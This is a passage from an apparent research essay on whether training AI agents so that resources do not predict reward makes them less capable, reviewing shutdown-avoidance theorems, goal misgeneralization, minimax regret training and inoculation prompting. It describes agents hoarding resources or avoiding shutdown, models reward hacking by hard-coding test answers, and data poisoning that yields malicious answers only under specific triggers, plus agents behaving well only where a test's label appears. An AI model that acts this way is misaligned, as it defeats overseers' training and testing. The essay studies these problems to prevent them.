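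If a goal in the set makes shutdown the best choice, it must give the shutdown state a higher reward than any of the n other states, since the agent could collect the reward in those states repeatedly. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these states creates a new goal, under which a patient agent would rather stay on and keep collecting the high reward. The new goal fits the training data equally well, because the agent never visited any of these states in training. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

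Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal, that rewards can't be negative, and that the agent is patient. Their assumption that training chooses at random among the goals compatible with it is hard to reconcile with experiments. After the coin was moved, the agent ran to the right-hand end, although most reward functions compatible with training would have given it no particular reason to do so. Training evidently favours some compatible goals over others.

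For decorrelation, a more important assumption is that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The swap works only because training didn't constrain the rewards in the new states. An accounting agent, though, will mostly get jobs that resemble its training jobs, with some surprises. And if developers train an agent in mazes with surplus keys, the goals that still fit its training must give sensible results in those mazes too. So the theorem is, if anything, a reason to include such situations in training.

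It is also about what an agent might want after training, whereas premise 1 is about what would help it do the job its developers gave it. Avoiding shutdown because of some stray goal doesn't make an agent better at, say, bookkeeping.

### How much of premise 1 is left

It is certain that free resources can't worsen the best available result, but this version of premise 1 is too weak to support the objection. It would still be true in a world where extra resources never helped anyone, and in that world a training mix where resources didn't pay off would be realistic.

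A stronger version, that having more options is better for most possible goals, is true in environments with the right symmetries. This gives some support to the idea that agents with varied and unpredictable jobs should keep options open. But we can't infer from it how often a particular agent will need those options, or whether their benefits will outweigh the downsides of keeping them open.

The objection holds only if, averaged over the deployment mix, the benefits of gathering resources for this agent's actual tasks outweigh the drawbacks. No theorem discussed here establishes that, and it's false for some agents, such as a spelling corrector that already has everything it needs. The claim is very plausible for an agent that runs a firm, but the evidence for this comes from experience of business and doesn't depend on any theorem about power.

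Even where resources help, we need to know how much. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. It tries to avoid Gallow's criticism by deriving the direction of the incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that without a magnitude, this establishes only an incentive and not a prediction. Similarly, we can know that money helps a firm without knowing whether the agent running it should spend an hour or a month raising more.

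How much the agent already has also matters, as it does with keys and chests. Premise 1 is most believable for agents with open-ended work and too few resources, and it becomes less believable as their resources grow.

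## When an unrepresentative training mix costs capability

Suppose premise 1 is true of a particular agent, so gathering resources is worthwhile on average in the jobs it will do. If gathering was not worthwhile in training, whether the agent gets worse at those jobs depends on how the training mix differs from the deployment mix.

### Three senses of "representative"

A training mix matches deployment in proportions if each kind of situation comes up as often in training as in use. It matches in range if every kind of situation that occurs in use also occurs in training, however rarely. It matches in best actions if whatever works best in a situation during training also works best in that situation during use.

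The office agent, for example, will be short of money in 80% of its real jobs. Its training mix has the wrong proportions if only a third of the jobs are short of money, and the wrong range if none are. If the developers leave the jobs alone but deduct points whenever the agent asks for money, the wrong actions score best, because the agent loses points even for requests that would have saved three hours of work.

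Developers can decorrelate money and reward by including more jobs that really do have generous budgets. This can change the proportions of jobs in training without changing their range or the best actions in each. Deducting points for every request would be simpler and would also break the link between money and reward, but it would teach the agent something false, much like Yudkowsky's example of 222 + 222 = 555.

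Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, define it as a change in how often different inputs occur while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. So the question about premise 3 is when a change in proportions alone does harm.

### Two situations and one choice

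Suppose an agent faces two types of job. In type A, money is short, so gathering more nets 9 and skipping it nets 6. In type B, the budget is ample, so gathering more nets 5 and skipping it nets 6. In deployment, 90% of jobs are type A.

An agent that can tell A from B learns to gather in A and skip in B. In deployment it earns 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7 per job. The training mix makes no difference as long as it includes both situations, because gathering earns 3 more than skipping in A whether A makes up 90% of training or 10%.

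An agent that cannot tell the two types of job apart has to treat every job alike. If a share p of its training jobs are type A, gathering earns an average of 9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 4p, and skipping earns 6. So the agent learns to gather when p is above 25% and to skip when p is below 25%. In deployment, where 90% of jobs are type A, always gathering earns an average of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6, while always skipping earns 6.

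When A makes up exactly 25% of training, gathering has no average payoff, which is full decorrelation. Training then favors neither policy, so this agent could end up with either value. With slightly less A, it loses 2.6 per job. But developers could cut A from 90% of training to 30%, shrinking the average advantage of gathering from 2.6 to 0.2, and the agent would lose nothing.

Many real agents would fall somewhere in between, with a clue that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the job description points to the right situation 80% of the time, and gathering is worthwhile whenever the odds of A are better than 1 to 3. In deployment the odds start at 9 to 1, and a clue pointing to B only cuts them to 9 to 4, so the agent should still gather. But if half the training jobs were of type A, the odds in training started at 1 to 1, and the same clue cut them to 1 to 4. The agent therefore learned to skip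 gathering whenever the clue pointed to B. In deployment it will skip gathering in a fifth of the jobs where money is short, because the clue is wrong that often.

The table shows what each agent earns per job in deployment after learning the best policy for its training mix.

| Share of A in training | Can tell A from B | Clue is right 80% of the time | Cannot tell A from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
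| 50% | 8.7 | 8.14 | 8.6 |
| 30% | 8.7 | 8.14 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 8.14 | 6 |
| 5% | 8.7 | 6 | 6 |
| 0% | 6, unless it generalises well | 6 | 6 |

After training with 50% or 30% A, the agent with a clue does worse than the agent without one. It relies on the clue too heavily because B was more common in training than it is in deployment. This problem goes away if the clue is right more than 27 times in 28, because following it is then the best policy in deployment too, and any training mix with between 2% and 90% A teaches the agent to follow it.

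The bottom row concerns the range of situations in training. If A never occurs there, even an agent that could tell the situations apart may never learn to gather, because skipping was always right. It might guess correctly that a shortage calls for more money, but its training reward does not favour that guess.

### Regret, and the part that no training removes

The general result behind the example uses regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a situation and what the best policy for that situation would earn. Skipping in A has a regret of 3, and gathering in B has a regret of 1.

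Write V(π; Λ) for the average value of a policy π on a mix of situations Λ, and G(π; Λ) for its average regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if policies can observe which situation they are in, then

G(π; Λ) = max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. The left-hand side compares π with a different specialist in every situation. The right-hand side compares it with the one policy that does best on the whole mix. The two are equal because a policy that observes the situation can copy the right specialist each time. In the example, a single policy earns 8.7, just as much as switching between an expert on A and an expert on B.

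A policy with no regret in any situation is therefore optimal for every mix of situations, whatever their proportions in training.

For an agent that can't observe its situation, an extra term appears:

G(π; Λ) = [max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)] + min G(π′; Λ),

where π′ now ranges only over the policies open to such an agent. The last term is the irreducible regret, the average regret that remains even under the best of those policies. In the example it is 0.1 in deployment, because an agent that always gathers loses 1 in a tenth of its jobs. An agent that always skips has a regret of 2.7, of which 2.6 comes from having learned the wrong policy and 0.1 from being unable to see. Only the 2.6 is a capability cost of decorrelation. The 0.1 would be there even if training copied deployment perfectly.

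Irreducible regret depends on the mix. Here it is the smaller of 3p and 1 − p, so it peaks at 0.75 when p is 25%. At that peak, gathering and skipping have the same average regret, which with two situations happens exactly when gathering brings no net gain. Being unable to tell the situations apart therefore causes the most regret on a fully decorrelated mix.

This is a problem for minimax regret training, which tries to minimize the policy's worst regret by training on the situations that currently produce the most regret. In the example, it would settle on a training mix of 25% A. The best response for an agent that can't tell A from B is to gather three-quarters of the time, which gives a regret of 0.75 in both situations. In deployment, that agent earns 7.95, which is 0.65 less than it could earn by always gathering. The paper's theorem for partly hidden situations allows a loss of up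 to the difference between the two irreducible regrets, 0.75 − 0.1, so the loss in the example is the largest the theorem allows. The paper suggests that a refined version of the rule could reduce the problem. If the agent can see its situation, both irreducible regrets are zero and the problem doesn't arise.

### Black ice

Jiang and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in a driving simulation. Some stretches of track had black ice, which the agent couldn't see in its camera image and on which the car could neither accelerate nor brake. Ice was rare under realistic conditions. One training method kept returning to the tracks where the agent seemed to have most to learn. This showed the agent too little ice, because dry tracks allowed higher scores and so left more room to fall short of the best possible score. On Formula 1 tracks with a realistic amount of ice, agents trained this way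 scored 543 on average, about 12% lower than the 616 scored by agents trained with a corrected version of the method.

The correction lets developers choose an unusual mix of tracks without teaching the agent that the mix is normal. At each step, a second simulator resamples the ice with the probability it would have in real use, given everything the agent has observed. The agent then learns from the outcome in that simulator. The corrected agents also did much better on unusually icy roads, scoring 195 with ice on 40% of the track, against 43 for the uncorrected ones.

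Developers can't use this correction to recover capability lost to decorrelation without undoing the decorrelation. An agent that can tell A from B doesn't become less capable in the first place. For an agent that can't, redrawing the situation at its real frequency would make gathering worth 8.6 and skipping worth 6 again throughout training, which restores the link between resources and reward that decorrelation is supposed to break. So where an agent can't tell whether resources will help, developers have to choose between teaching it the best policy on average and teaching it that gathering is not usually worthwhile. The objection to decorrelation is right about these cases. The correction also requires a simulator that developers can reset to any state and a good estimate of the deployment mix.

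### Finding out on the job

An agent that can't tell its situation at the start may find out as it goes along. Suppose the office agent does H jobs in a row for the same client, all of the same type. It could gather money for the first job, then keep gathering if it nets 9 and stop if it nets 5. This policy loses nothing in A, and in B it loses 1 only on the first job.

During training, this policy beats always skipping when 3Hp > 1 − p, or p > 1/(3H + 1). The threshold is the familiar 25% for a single job, about 3% for ten jobs, and about 0.3% for a hundred. In deployment the agent earns 8.7 − 0.1/H per job. So an agent with a memory and a few repeated jobs can learn from a training mix in which A is quite rare and still do almost as well as one that knew its situation from the start.

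Engineers often train a robot's controller in simulation and vary friction, weights and lighting at random between episodes, which is called domain randomization. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, modelled this as a set of simulated environments, one of which matches the real world. Each training episode uses an environment drawn at random, and the agent isn't told which one. They then asked how much worse an agent with the best average performance in simulation would do in the real environment than a policy made for that environment.

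For an agent with memory and a finite set of environments, the total loss grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long tasks. If the environments are clearly different from one another, the total loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of steps. Without memory, the loss per step may never shrink in the worst case. The proof for clearly different environments uses an agent that first runs informative tests, rules out environments that don't fit the results, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. Chen and colleagues show that the policy with the best average can't be much worse than this agent's policy, but they don't claim that trained agents behave this way.

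The bound still depends on the proportions of environments in training. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every environment. The policy with the lowest average loss must then lose at most C on average, but all of that loss could fall in a single environment. If that environment makes up a tenth of training, the loss there could be as much as 10C. The guarantee therefore weakens as environments like the real one become rarer in training. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

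Sometimes an agent doesn't need to identify its environment. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller has to keep a single number x near zero on either of two machines. At each step, one machine multiplies x by 1.1 and the other multiplies it by −1.1, and both then add the controller's correction. If the correction is k times the current x, it has to satisfy |1.1 + k| < 1 for one machine and |−1.1 + k| < 1 for the other, and no k satisfies both. But a correction of −0.21 times the previous x stabilises both machines, so the controller doesn't need to identify which one it is running.

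Even if a good policy of this kind exists, training may not find it. Fujinami and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient training finds the best controller with a given length of memory if the machines are similar enough and training starts from a controller that already stabilises them all reasonably well. They suspect the similarity condition is stricter than necessary.

Memory helps only if the agent can recover from early mistakes. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited number of steps on average, and they show that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the task. A robot arm that misses a cup can try again, but a firm that discovers in June that it needed a cash reserve may be bankrupt by July, and remembering the mistake won't help it. The insurance cases Gwern described remain the hardest for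 decorrelation, because the evidence often arrives after the decision.

### Training that stops short of the best policy

So far every agent has learned the best policy for its training mix. Actual training usually produces a slightly worse policy, and then the mix's proportions can matter even for an agent that sees its situation perfectly.

Suppose A makes up 1% of training and the agent skips in every job. It loses 3 in one job out of a hundred, an average of 0.03 per job, which is easy to miss in a training curve. In deployment, where A makes up 90% of jobs, the same policy loses an average of 2.7 per job. In general, a shortfall in training can be multiplied in deployment by at most the largest ratio between a situation's share of deployment and its share of training. That ratio is 90 here. If A made up 25% of training, the ratio would be 3.6, so a shortfall of 0.03 could become at most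 about 0.11.

The same arithmetic favours decorrelation when surplus is rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses it to prove that an agent can be trained to very near the best average score and still pursue the wrong goal in situations that were rare enough in training. Its experiments with different training mixes confirm this.

A rare situation also provides less data. Ge and colleagues studied this for models that predict an output from an input. They call a model well specified if some setting of its parameters gives exactly the right relation between the two. For many such models, they prove that simply finding the best fit to the training data, with no adjustment for the deployment mix, is as good as any other method up to a constant factor. The mismatch therefore does not call for any correction, but it does affect how much data the model needs. The error after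 n examples is roughly proportional to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where I_S and I_T measure how much a typical example from training and from deployment, respectively, reveals about the parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix.

Suppose a model has to learn one number about situation A and another about situation B from equally noisy examples, and A makes up 90% of deployment. If A makes up a share p of training, the trace is 0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p). It is 2 when training matches deployment, about 3.7 when p is 25%, and about 90 when p is 1%. To reach the same accuracy as the matched mix, the fully decorrelated mix (p = 25%) therefore takes nearly twice as many examples, and the 1% mix takes about 45 times as many.

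Reinforcement learning could be worse than this, since an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Once it has mostly stopped gathering resources, it gets little further evidence about whether gathering would help.

Developers can avoid losing data by adding jobs instead of replacing them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training jobs are type A. Replacing A jobs with type B until A makes up 25% of the mix leaves only 250 A jobs. Adding 2,600 type B jobs gives the same proportions and keeps all 900 A jobs, but makes training 3.6 times as long. Even though the agent learns nothing false, it ends up less capable than it could have been if the developers would otherwise have used the extra computing time to train it on more useful work.

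They could also get more out of fewer jobs by varying them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies how a model can learn to ignore features that predict the answer in training but fail elsewhere. Its theory predicts that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. If the misleading feature behaves the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not reveal which features to rely on. Even when the data are sufficient in principle, finding the right features can take far too much computation. On artificial problems, an exhaustive search needed far fewer examples than the best practical method. The theory suggests that ten thousand copies of the same overfunded job would probably teach an office agent less about when to stop asking for money than a smaller set in which the surplus is sometimes cash, sometimes staff and sometimes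 time.

### Models too small for both lessons

Some models can distinguish two situations but can't represent the right behaviour in both. Suppose the first £100 of extra budget saves two hours and the next £100 saves ten minutes, but the agent can only learn a single rate at which money saves time. The rate it learns will depend on how often training jobs were short of the first £100 and how often the second.

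*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this for linear models. A linear model is misspecified when no choice of weights reproduces the true relation, and the best approximation then depends on which inputs matter in the target mix. Ge and colleagues prove that, for misspecified models, the best fit to the unweighted training data is no longer the best method. Weighting each training example by how much more common it is in deployment than in training can work better. But for decorrelation, this has the same drawback as the correction for black ice, because it would count the A jobs more heavily until gathering was worthwhile again.

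Ge and colleagues think that well-specified models are increasingly the relevant case, because modern models have so many parameters that they can represent almost any relation. That is plausible for a choice as simple as gathering in A and skipping in B, but large language models have to learn many things at once. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what a language model learns from one part of its training mix can change abruptly with the model's size and that part's share of the mix. The frequency at which the change happens follows a power law in model size. Gradually reducing the share of jobs where money is short could therefore have little effect until the share crosses a threshold, and then a large effect. The paper studies knowledge acquisition, not resource gathering, so it doesn't show where such a threshold would be for an agent.

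### How a model fills the gaps

Very large models have a different problem when they have more parameters than their training data can determine. Many settings then fit the data equally well, and which one a model learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference among them. The main theorem of Ge and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes a single best fit.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) describes a model that predicts y from two features, z₁ and z₂, where y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The model also sees a third feature, s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. Removing s can make the model less accurate, even though s is calculated from z₁ and z₂ and so adds no information about y.

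The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Khani and Liang assume that the model picks the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, as ordinary training tends to do in linear models. Without s, it puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, for a sum of 4. With s, it can put 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which fits just as well and has a sum of 2. Its prediction is then z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

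The correct weight on z₂ is 2. If α is 1.5, the model with s is off by 0.5, while the model without s is off by 2. If α is −1, the model with s is off by 3, so removing s helps. Removing s raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. Because the training example contains no evidence about z₂, both models' weights on it are guesses, and including s only changes the guess.

Khani and Liang also found small losses in practice. Removing a misleading feature lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% on pairs of handwritten digits, from 83.5% to 82.5% on photographs of celebrities, and from 90.1% to 89.0% on toxic comments. Accuracy changed more for some groups within the data. The photograph model had to detect lipstick, and the removed feature was whether the person wore earrings. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 59% for people with earrings but no lipstick and fell from 95% to 84% for people with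 both.

These were small models with 500 or 1,000 labelled examples, and more training data narrowed the gap on the digits. Khani and Liang also used the model that had the feature to label extra examples, then trained a model without the feature on them. This recovered all of the average loss on the digits, most of it on the photographs and about half on the comments. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much capability a current agent would lose, but the mechanism could still operate wherever training leaves an agent's behaviour undetermined. An office agent that learns from well-funded jobs to stop asking for money might also stop asking for access to files, even if no training job ever gave it more access than it needed. It might also keep asking for access, since the reward in training would be the same either way.

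Decorrelation, though, only changes how well the budget predicts reward, and the agent can still see its budget. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) show why the difference between decorrelating a feature and removing it matters in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some misleading features in this task are irrelevant, such as exclamation marks that happen to accompany one answer. Others are necessary but not sufficient. The word "not" doesn't settle whether two sentences contradict each other, but a model that didn't use it would make bad mistakes.

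Money is more like the word "not" than like an exclamation mark, because it isn't enough for the agent to succeed, but in situation A the agent does worse without it. Joshi and colleagues erased a necessary feature, the overlap in wording between two sentences, from a model's internal representation. Accuracy dropped sharply, whereas erasing punctuation had little effect. When they instead balanced the training data so that overlap no longer predicted the answer, overlap remained as easy to detect inside the model as before. This suggests that changing the training mix need not make an agent lose track of its resources, but that trying to delete the concept of resources could seriously harm its performance.

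Models trained only on balanced, high-overlap examples still did badly on low-overlap ones, particularly when the second sentence did follow from the first. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap examples often depend on synonyms, while low-overlap ones may require knowing, for example, that northern Canada is cold. An office agent trained only on well-funded jobs could have a similar gap. Even if it recognised a shortage, it would have had no practice at deciding whom to ask for money, how much to ask for, or what to do if refused.

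## Separating resources from reward only in some contexts

Developers who worry about hoarding can leave money useful in most of an office agent's training and change the rest, rather than training it only on well-funded jobs. This is the first reply to the claim that separating resources from reward must make agents less capable.

To separate resources from reward in only some contexts, developers could include a small share of jobs where the budget happens to be ample. They could also set aside a recognisable class of tasks, such as all jobs labelled "fully funded", in which extra money never raises the score. Or they could leave all the payoffs unchanged and add an instruction to jobs where accumulating money raises the score, telling the agent that doing so is acceptable there. This last technique, a form of inoculation prompting, leaves money as predictive of reward as before but aims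 to change what the agent learns from the correlation.

### Two coins in a hundred

The oldest evidence comes from CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier. The agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the training levels for each. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the wrong behaviour, and larger shares reduced it further.

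They measured the mistake by how often an agent missed a randomly placed coin but still reached the end of the level. An agent that always runs right will sometimes hit the coin by luck, so they compared the results with those of an agent that could not see the coin. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training did better than the agent that could not see it.

They also counted failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end. They counted these on the training levels, where the coin was usually in its ordinary place, so this tested whether the randomly placed coins had made the agent worse at the normal game. Their conclusions, though, were about the agent pursuing the wrong goal. The 2% result is good evidence that the fix worked, but not that it left the agent's capability intact.

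A second experiment in the same paper is less encouraging. In a maze game, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and made the region larger from one training run to the next. The agents still learned to head for the corner until the region was quite large. Varying the cheese's position did not prevent this in the earlier runs because the cheese never moved far enough.

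### Three grid worlds

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests much smaller shares of unusual levels, and one of its three games involves a resource. In each game, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze and earns reward only for reaching cheese or, in the third game, for opening chests. Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mix.

| Game | Usual levels | Unusual levels | Share of unusual levels that ordinary training needed |
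|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The researchers varied the share of unusual levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and then faced 256 unusual levels.

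At shares below those in the table, the mice moved around competently but ran to the wrong thing, either the empty corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the less reward a mouse earned, the more keys it tended to carry on average.

The 10% figure for Keys and Chests is the best evidence for the reply, because keys are a true resource. Only a tenth of the mazes had surplus keys, and collecting every key made sense in the rest, so keys still predicted reward across training as a whole. The hoarding disappeared even though keys and reward were far from fully decorrelated.

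The thresholds depend on details of the games. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to bias the network toward the dish. With only one copy of each, ordinary training worked fairly well even with very few unusual levels, but it did worse with more copies of the dish's position. An office agent sees its budget in nearly every job, so we can't safely assume that 1% would be enough for money.

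More training also helps, up to a point. In the same game, a share of 0.1% was too small at 200 million steps but became enough with more training. With still smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps with most of the methods described next.

### Choosing levels by regret

Those methods are practical forms of minimax regret training. The training program stores 4,096 levels where the agent's regret seems highest and repeatedly trains the agent on them. A mouse that hoards keys earns less reward than it could in mazes with spare keys, so those mazes build up in the store. Once the mouse stops hoarding, its regret in those mazes shrinks and other mazes replace them.

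One version also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall or a key, so that a single rare maze can become many similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits never changed how many keys and chests a maze had, so editing could produce a surplus maze only from another surplus maze.

In Cheese in the Corner, every version of regret-based selection worked when unusual levels made up 1% of the mix instead of 10%. The best version combined level edits with an exact calculation of the highest possible score, and it worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. When the researchers allowed edits that turned usual levels into unusual ones, the original mix didn't need any unusual levels.

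To calculate the best possible score exactly for each maze in Keys and Chests, the program checked 21,600 possible orders in which to collect the objects. Nobody could do the same calculation for a job in an accounts department. A more practical version estimates the best possible score as the best score the agent has ever reached in that level, but this version failed in Keys and Chests.

For example, suppose the best route through a surplus maze earns 2.9, while a mouse that hoards every time has never earned more than 2.7 there. The mouse's real regret is 0.2, but the estimate is zero, so the program has no reason to keep the maze. A lucky run could correct the estimate, but the paper notes that high scores rarely happen by chance in these mazes because chests are so scarce. With this estimate, the version with edits did worse than drawing mazes at random, apparently because its extra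 flexibility let it follow the bad estimates further.

The practical version of the method failed in the only one of the three games that contains a resource, which casts some doubt on using it for office agents. The paper suggests training a separate network to estimate the best possible score. For office work, developers might get a usable estimate from a second agent told to finish the job with the money it already has.

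### What the mice lost

In these experiments, return on the usual levels is the closest thing to a measure of lost capability. In Keys and Chests, the usual levels are the ones where keys are scarce, and a mouse that had learned to leave keys alone would do badly on them.

When up to 10% of the training levels were unusual, return on the usual levels stayed high under every training method. When all of them were unusual, it stayed high in the two cheese games but fell in Keys and Chests. The mice in that game had never seen a shortage of keys in training and did worse when they met one. The researchers didn't test any shares between 10% and 100%, so we don't know where the loss begins.

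The mice also had the advantage of seeing the whole maze, including every key and chest, so they could tell at once whether it had a surplus. The arithmetic in Section 4 predicts little or no loss for an agent that can tell this.

Regret-based selection took longer to run because the program had to play extra levels to decide which ones to keep. Runs took about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games and 110 instead of 60 in Keys and Chests.

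Choosing levels badly can reduce capability much more. The researchers also tried a program that picked the levels with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret. In Cheese in the Corner, mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese made up most of the program's store, about 80% for most mixes. No policy can earn anything in such a maze, so the mouse had little to learn from and performed poorly even on the usual levels. Developers who look for hard cases by picking the jobs with the worst results could likewise end up training an office agent mostly on jobs that nobody can finish.

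### Saying that hoarding is allowed

Two teams published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025. The general method is to train the model on data with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

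The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on cases where the training data reward something the developers don't want. In one experiment, a small model learned from programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. During training, the researchers added an instruction to the prompts, such as to write code that works only on the test provided. When tested without the instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems properly than a model trained on the same programs without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model also did better than before training, although it had trained only on programs that cheated.

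Their experiment with restaurant reviews is closer to the problem of resources. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and other reviews always had low ones. In the test data, this pattern was reversed. A model trained normally relied on the pattern and did badly. With the best wording, telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. The training data still contained the correlation, but the model relied on it much less when tested without the instruction.

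If this works for resources, developers could keep a simulated business that rewards accumulating cash and tell the agent that amassing as much as possible is fine in this exercise. The tasks and their payoffs would stay the same, so the training mix would be no less representative than before. The instruction might also affect which motive the agent learns. An agent with decent aims could reasonably corner the market in a game if told that the game allows it, whereas doing so without permission fits better with an agent that wants power for itself. This is a conjecture, and none of the experiments here tested it with an agent that gathers resources.

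The side effects were mostly small, but they weren't zero:

- In the larger of the two models that Tan and colleagues trained on capitalised Spanish, inoculating against Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals, which it was supposed to keep.
- On a mathematics task, most of the instructions that reduced flattery in the experiments of Wichers and colleagues also reduced accuracy slightly. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.
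- When the training data contained no bad behaviour to begin with, inoculation caused no significant loss on the tasks themselves, but one of the two models they checked became worse at following instructions.

Wording would matter for resources too. An instruction to "raise as much money as you can" might teach the agent not to raise any unless someone tells it to, and the office agent does need money for some jobs. It would be safer to describe the excess, such as raising more money than the job could use. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better, so developers could test several and choose the one that produced the most hoarding. They would have to know in advance that hoarding was the problem, as they do in this case.

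Both 2025 papers trained models to imitate written examples, whereas an agent learns to hoard by trial and error. Later work has tried reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt during training, when the prompt included the instruction, and almost never once the instruction was removed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to exploit their scoring under such instructions did about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that never learned to. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), citing other work, describes the protection in reinforcement learning as only partial. It also notes that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

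### Coins, keys and money

One objection to the CoinRun example is that the right-hand end of a level isn't a resource. Running right doesn't help an agent when the coin is somewhere else, so the agent loses nothing useful by learning to look for the coin. An agent that loses interest in money, however, could lose something useful.

Keys and Chests is the best answer, since the mouse learned to stop hoarding keys and still collected them when they were scarce. But keys are a very simple resource. The mouse can count them, each opens exactly one chest, and it never has to consider whether more chests will appear later. The experiment is a reasonable model of an office agent whose job description states the budget and lists the costs, but a poor model of an agent that runs a firm.

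### How many surplus jobs is enough?

With a fresh maze every 128 steps, 400 million steps of training would use about 3.1 million mazes, so a 10% share with surplus keys would be about 310,000 mazes. No company would write that many well-funded office jobs by hand. A smaller share of 1%, or about 31,000 mazes, wasn't enough under ordinary training.

This training might not have to make agents less capable. The mouse's network started from scratch and had to learn what keys were, while a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about budgets and people who had enough money. Developers can also create surplus jobs by raising the budget of existing ones, much as the most permissive edits produced surplus mazes. This would take little work, although somebody would still have to check that the extra money is useless in the edited job.

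There is some evidence that small shares of training data can affect language models, but it isn't reassuring because it comes from bad examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and code with security holes. With only 5% insecure code, the models still gave some malicious answers to unrelated questions when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. We can't assume that a small share of good examples would also affect a model's behavior.

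### When the unusual jobs have the wrong score

All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this assumption and notes that reward functions may well be wrong in such corner cases. For example, suppose developers give an agent running a simulated vending business more cash than the business can use, but still score the agent on its final bank balance. Money is still useful to the agent, because every extra pound adds to its score.

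Regret-based selection would make this mistake worse. An agent that sensibly stopped raising money would score below the maximum, so the program would select those jobs and train the agent on them until it hoarded.

Developers need to get the score right only in a limited set of jobs that they design for the purpose. In those jobs, they can score the finished work and the time it took, and ignore how much money the agent has left. Checking such a score is much easier than finding a perfect one for running a business. Where even that is too hard, inoculation prompting has an advantage because it was designed for training data that reward the wrong thing.

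### "Not here"

The most serious objection is that the agent may learn not to hoard in jobs where hoarding isn't rewarded, but keep the drive to hoard everywhere else. Language models are good at learning rules that apply only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a malicious answer when asked how to make a quick buck, so it would have passed ordinary safety tests. But it gave one 4.3% of the time when the same question was about the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

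An agent could likewise learn to behave differently in different training contexts. If gaining money always increases reward in simulated businesses but never does in jobs labelled "fully funded", the agent may become restrained in the labelled jobs and greedy in the businesses. A test that includes the label would not detect the greed.

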